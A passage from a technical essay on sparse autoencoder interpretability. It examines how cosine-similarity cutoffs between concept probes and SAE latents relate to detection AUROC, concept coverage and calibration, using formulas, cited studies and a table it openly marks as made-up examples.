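It would be convenient if some cosine guaranteed a good detector, but none does, because detection also depends on how far apart the two classes are. Take the simplest case. Activations with and without the concept form two bell-shaped clouds of equal size, with the same noise in every direction, and their centers are d′ standard deviations apart. The best probe points from one center to the other. Along an encoder vector whose cosine with this probe is c, the noise is unchanged, but the centers are only d′c apart. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative score therefore has a mean of d′c and a standard deviation of √2, and AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

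AUROC = Φ(d′c/√2)

As before, Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to a point.

| Separation d′ | c = 1 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.3 | Cosine needed for an AUROC of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.62 | Out of reach |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 8 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.23 |

A latent with a cosine of 0.3 to the probe for a very distinct concept can detect that concept better than a perfectly aligned latent detects a faint concept. A researcher who requires a cosine of 0.7 for both concepts would reject the first latent and accept the second.

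We can calculate the separation, d′, from the probe's AUROC, since c = 1 for the probe. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 has d′ = 1.81, and a latent with a cosine of 0.6 to it would have an AUROC of 0.78. With d′ = 4, the same cosine gives an AUROC of 0.96. The claim from the Othello experiment that a cosine of 0.6 is enough for a nearly perfect classifier therefore holds only when the probe itself is nearly perfect, and the experiment included probes with an AUROC just above 0.9.

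Real activations don't have the same noise in every direction. If the clouds share some other shape, the formula still holds with the covariance-weighted cosine in place of c and the best filter's separation in place of d′. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the best filter's separation was 1.49, the plain cosine was 0.78 and the weighted cosine was 0.60. The formula gives the correct AUROC of 0.74 with the weighted cosine, but 0.79 with the plain one.

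A larger omission is the latent's cutoff, since the formula describes the encoder's score before the latent sets low values to zero. Suppose d′ = 4 and c = 0.5, so the class means are two standard deviations apart along the encoder vector. If the latent becomes active two standard deviations above the mean of the negatives, it is active on half of the positives and about 2% of the negatives. All the inactive examples tie at zero, so the AUROC falls from 0.92 for the encoder's score to 0.74 for the latent's activation.

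Sparsity also sets a limit that no cosine can overcome. If a latent is active on a share r of the positives, its AUROC can't exceed

0.5 + r/2

because the remaining positives at best tie with the negatives. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses this reasoning to explain why so few of its latents align with any land-cover concept. It required an AUROC of 0.65, so a latent had to be active on at least 30% of a concept's pixels, but the average latent was active on only 1.6% of all pixels. (The study also counted latents that mark a concept by being inactive on it, to which the same limit applies with the other pixels.) An AUROC of 0.9, the standard in the Othello experiment, requires activity on at least 80% of the positives. A latent for one kind of case within a concept would fail that standard however well its vector aligned with the probe.

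AUROC also ignores how common the concept is. If only one example in a hundred contains the concept, the latent with the AUROC of 0.74 would be wrong more than four times out of five when it is active, because the 2% of negatives that activate it far outnumber the positives that do.

### Does a high cosine mean similar activations?

The best evidence that latents with a high cosine behave similarly comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which reports that decoder cosine correlates with activation similarity (R² = 0.87 for pairs of latents with a cosine above 0.5). The pairs came from dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. Both latents in one pair with a cosine of 0.99 were strongly active on the same inputs and made the same next words more likely.

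In this comparison, at least, a low best cosine usually meant that the smaller dictionary lacked something that the larger one had. The larger dictionary had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller one had decoder cosines of only about 0.3 with it. On inputs that activated this latent, reconstruction error rose by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and by 0.29 for the larger. The researchers found a similar pattern on average across 657 latents without a close counterpart.

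This is encouraging for matching two dictionaries, but it doesn't give a cutoff for probes. The pairs were all latents, and many of the best latent-to-probe cosines are near or below 0.5, where the figure of 0.87 doesn't apply. The relationship may not even hold for two latents in the same dictionary. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 21.5% of such pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 were active on almost entirely different tokens. The two results may still be compatible. Two dictionaries trained on the same layer are likely to contain copies of the same latent, whereas a single dictionary gains little from a second copy, so similar decoder vectors within it more often belong to latents that are active on different tokens.

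### How much coverage depends on the cutoff

Coverage is sensitive to the cutoff when many concepts score close to it. In the Earth-embedding study, raising the AUROC cutoff from 0.60 to 0.65 reduced one BatchTopK SAE's coverage from 140 of the 159 land-map classes (88%) to 116 (73%).

The researchers chose 0.65 for their main comparison as a compromise between real signal and errors in the maps, which are imperfect and partly contradict each other. That is a fair reason to avoid a very low or a very high cutoff, but it hardly decides between 0.60 and 0.65. The choice affects the comparison with other representations too:

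| Representation | Classes covered at 0.60 | Classes covered at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw embedding | 151 | 147 |
| Principal components | 153 | 143 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 140 | 116 |
| Same SAE with a random, untrained decoder | 129 | 110 |

At 0.60 the raw embedding covers 11 more classes than the SAE, and at 0.65 it covers 31 more. Principal components (the directions in which the embeddings vary most) cover more classes than the raw embedding at one cutoff and fewer at the other. The trained decoder's lead over a random one falls from 11 classes to 6. Each row comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but changing the cutoff is enough to change the conclusion.

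Whether a cosine counts as a match depends on the choice of probe and latent vector as well as the cutoff. For each of ten concepts, the next table gives a made-up value for the highest cosine between the concept's probe and any latent in a dictionary.

| Concept | Encoder, classifier probe | Decoder, classifier probe | Encoder, difference of means | Decoder, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
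| French text | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Python code | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Dates | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Negation | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Past tense | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Questions | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Legal terms | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Medical advice | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Politeness | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sarcasm | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

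The cosines are mostly higher when a filter meets a filter or a pattern meets a pattern, as in the earlier worked examples. Dates are an exception. Imagine that most of the examples with dates came from news articles, so that the difference of means points partly toward news while the classifier largely ignores it. Counting the matches at 0.4 and 0.7 gives:

| Cutoff | Encoder, classifier probe | Decoder, classifier probe | Encoder, difference of means | Decoder, difference of means |
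|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The same dictionary can have a concept coverage of 10% or 90%, depending on the cosine cutoff. The choice of probe and vector hardly matters at the lower cutoff, because nearly everything passes, but it matters as much as the cutoff does at the higher one.

Two comparisons can also match the same number of concepts but disagree about which ones. At 0.7, the first and last columns both give five matches, but only French text, Python code and negation are in both lists. The encoder comparison also matches dates and past tense, while the decoder comparison also matches questions and medical advice. Two researchers could therefore publish the same coverage for the same dictionary and disagree about four of the ten concepts.

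### Alternatives to a fixed cutoff

One alternative is to measure how far the best latent's cosine is above the second-best's, since that gap made the first-letter matches convincing. The ratio of the two cosines is a better measure than their difference because random error in the probe leaves the ratio roughly unchanged.

The rule fails when a concept is split across several latents. The latents for lowercase and capital "L" both aligned with the same probe, so neither could have a much higher cosine than the other, and the five beer-bottle latents would have the same problem. A researcher could instead look for the largest drop in cosine near the top of the list and count every latent above it as part of the match. But a group of latents needs its own test. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, which scores groups by the F1 of their combined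 activations, warns that picking the latents with the highest individual scores tends to produce a group that is redundant rather than complementary. Picking the highest cosines carries the same risk.

A ratio rule can also lead to the opposite conclusion from a cutoff. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* counted the latents that stand for a word under several rules. One was a cosine above 0.42, and another required a large enough ratio between a latent's best and second-best words. (This ranks words for each latent, while a probe search ranks latents for each concept.) The counts for one ReLU SAE at three dictionary sizes, the largest four times the smallest, were:

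| Rule | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine above 0.42 | 3,308 | 3,765 | 4,181 |
| Ratio of best to second-best word | 380 | 175 | 45 |
| All conditions together | 97 | 31 | 16 |

The largest dictionary has the most latents with a clear meaning under the first rule and the fewest under the others. The rules also rank types of SAE differently. At the smallest size, this SAE had more than three times as many latents above 0.42 as one of the Matryoshka SAEs, a type in which the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation on its own. But the Matryoshka SAE had more latents that met all the conditions, 125 compared with 97.

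Another option is to set the cutoff as a fraction of the split-half ceiling, the highest cosine expected between a perfect latent and a noisy probe. Suppose this ceiling is 0.95 for one concept and 0.75 for another with fewer examples, and that each has a latent whose true cosine is 0.9. The measured cosines would be about 0.86 and 0.68. A fixed cutoff of 0.7 would accept the first latent and reject the second, although they are equally good. A cutoff at 80% of the ceiling (0.76 and 0.60) would accept both.

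This adjustment makes comparisons fairer when a list includes both common and rare concepts. It doesn't correct for a biased set of examples, a mismatch between filter and pattern, or differences in separation that make equal cosines mean different things for detection. It is also too lenient when the probe is very poor. With a ceiling of 0.2, the cutoff would be 0.16, barely above the cosines of typical absorbing latents, so the probe has to meet some minimum standard before the adjustment is used.

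A more direct approach is to calibrate the cutoff against whatever the cosine is supposed to predict. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, for example, plots how well the highest cosine predicts whether an added latent will help or hurt, over all possible cutoffs. For probes, a researcher could take the top latent for each concept, measure how well it detects the concept on held-out examples, and find the lowest cosine above which, say, 90% of the latents detect their concepts well enough.

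Calibration can also reveal that no cutoff is any good. In one layer of Pythia-160M, Droste and colleagues removed single latents from the output of the MLP, a part of the layer that adds to the residual stream. They then tested whether this strongly changed a latent in the residual stream just after the layer. Their results can be sorted by the decoder cosine between the removed latent and the one tested for a change:

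| Decoder cosine | Share of tested cases with a strong effect | Share of all strong effects found |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 14.5% | 100% |
| At least 0.5 | 66.2% | 10% |
| At least 0.7 | 70.2% | 6% |

A high cosine is a decent sign of a strong effect, with little difference between cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.7. But either cutoff misses at least nine in ten strong effects, and a researcher who had simply adopted 0.7 would not have noticed how many were missing. Each case also involved a third latent, from the residual stream just before that layer. Counting its cosine as well doesn't solve the problem, because both cosines were below 0.4 in 62.1% of the strong cases. In a partial test on Gemma-3-4B, the figure was only 18.9%, so the failure may be less severe in other models.

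The main objection to calibration is that it is often unnecessary. Anyone who trained a probe had labeled examples of the concept, so they can run held-out examples through the encoder and check how well the top few latents detect it, without a formula. This is slower than computing a cosine, but it involves only a few latents per concept. Cosine similarity then serves to shortlist latents, which is how Chanin and colleagues use their 0.025 cutoff. A calibrated cutoff is more useful when someone has the probe directions but not the data, or wants to screen many dictionaries. It should be calibrated on the same model and layer, and on concepts with similar separations, because the required cosine varies widely in the AUROC table.

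The simplest way to improve a claim about coverage is to plot coverage against the full range of cutoffs. Paulo and Belrose plot the share of latents common to two training runs this way before choosing a cutoff of 0.7. Readers can then apply their own cutoff and see how sharply coverage changes near the reported one. A second curve for a baseline, such as a dictionary with a random decoder, shows whether the trained dictionary does better at every cutoff.

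If every concept's best cosine is between 0 and 1, the area under the curve is the average of the best cosines, because each concept counts toward coverage from a cutoff of 0 up to its own cosine. Conjecture used this average on toy data, calling it "mean max cosine similarity", but with the true directions instead of probe directions. For the ten made-up concepts it is 0.65, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.67 in the four columns. These averages don't depend on a cutoff, but they still depend on the probe and on the latent vector. The first and last are close even though different concepts have good matches in those two columns. A table of each concept's best latent and its cosine would show these differences, and it would take up little space for any hand-labeled list of concepts.
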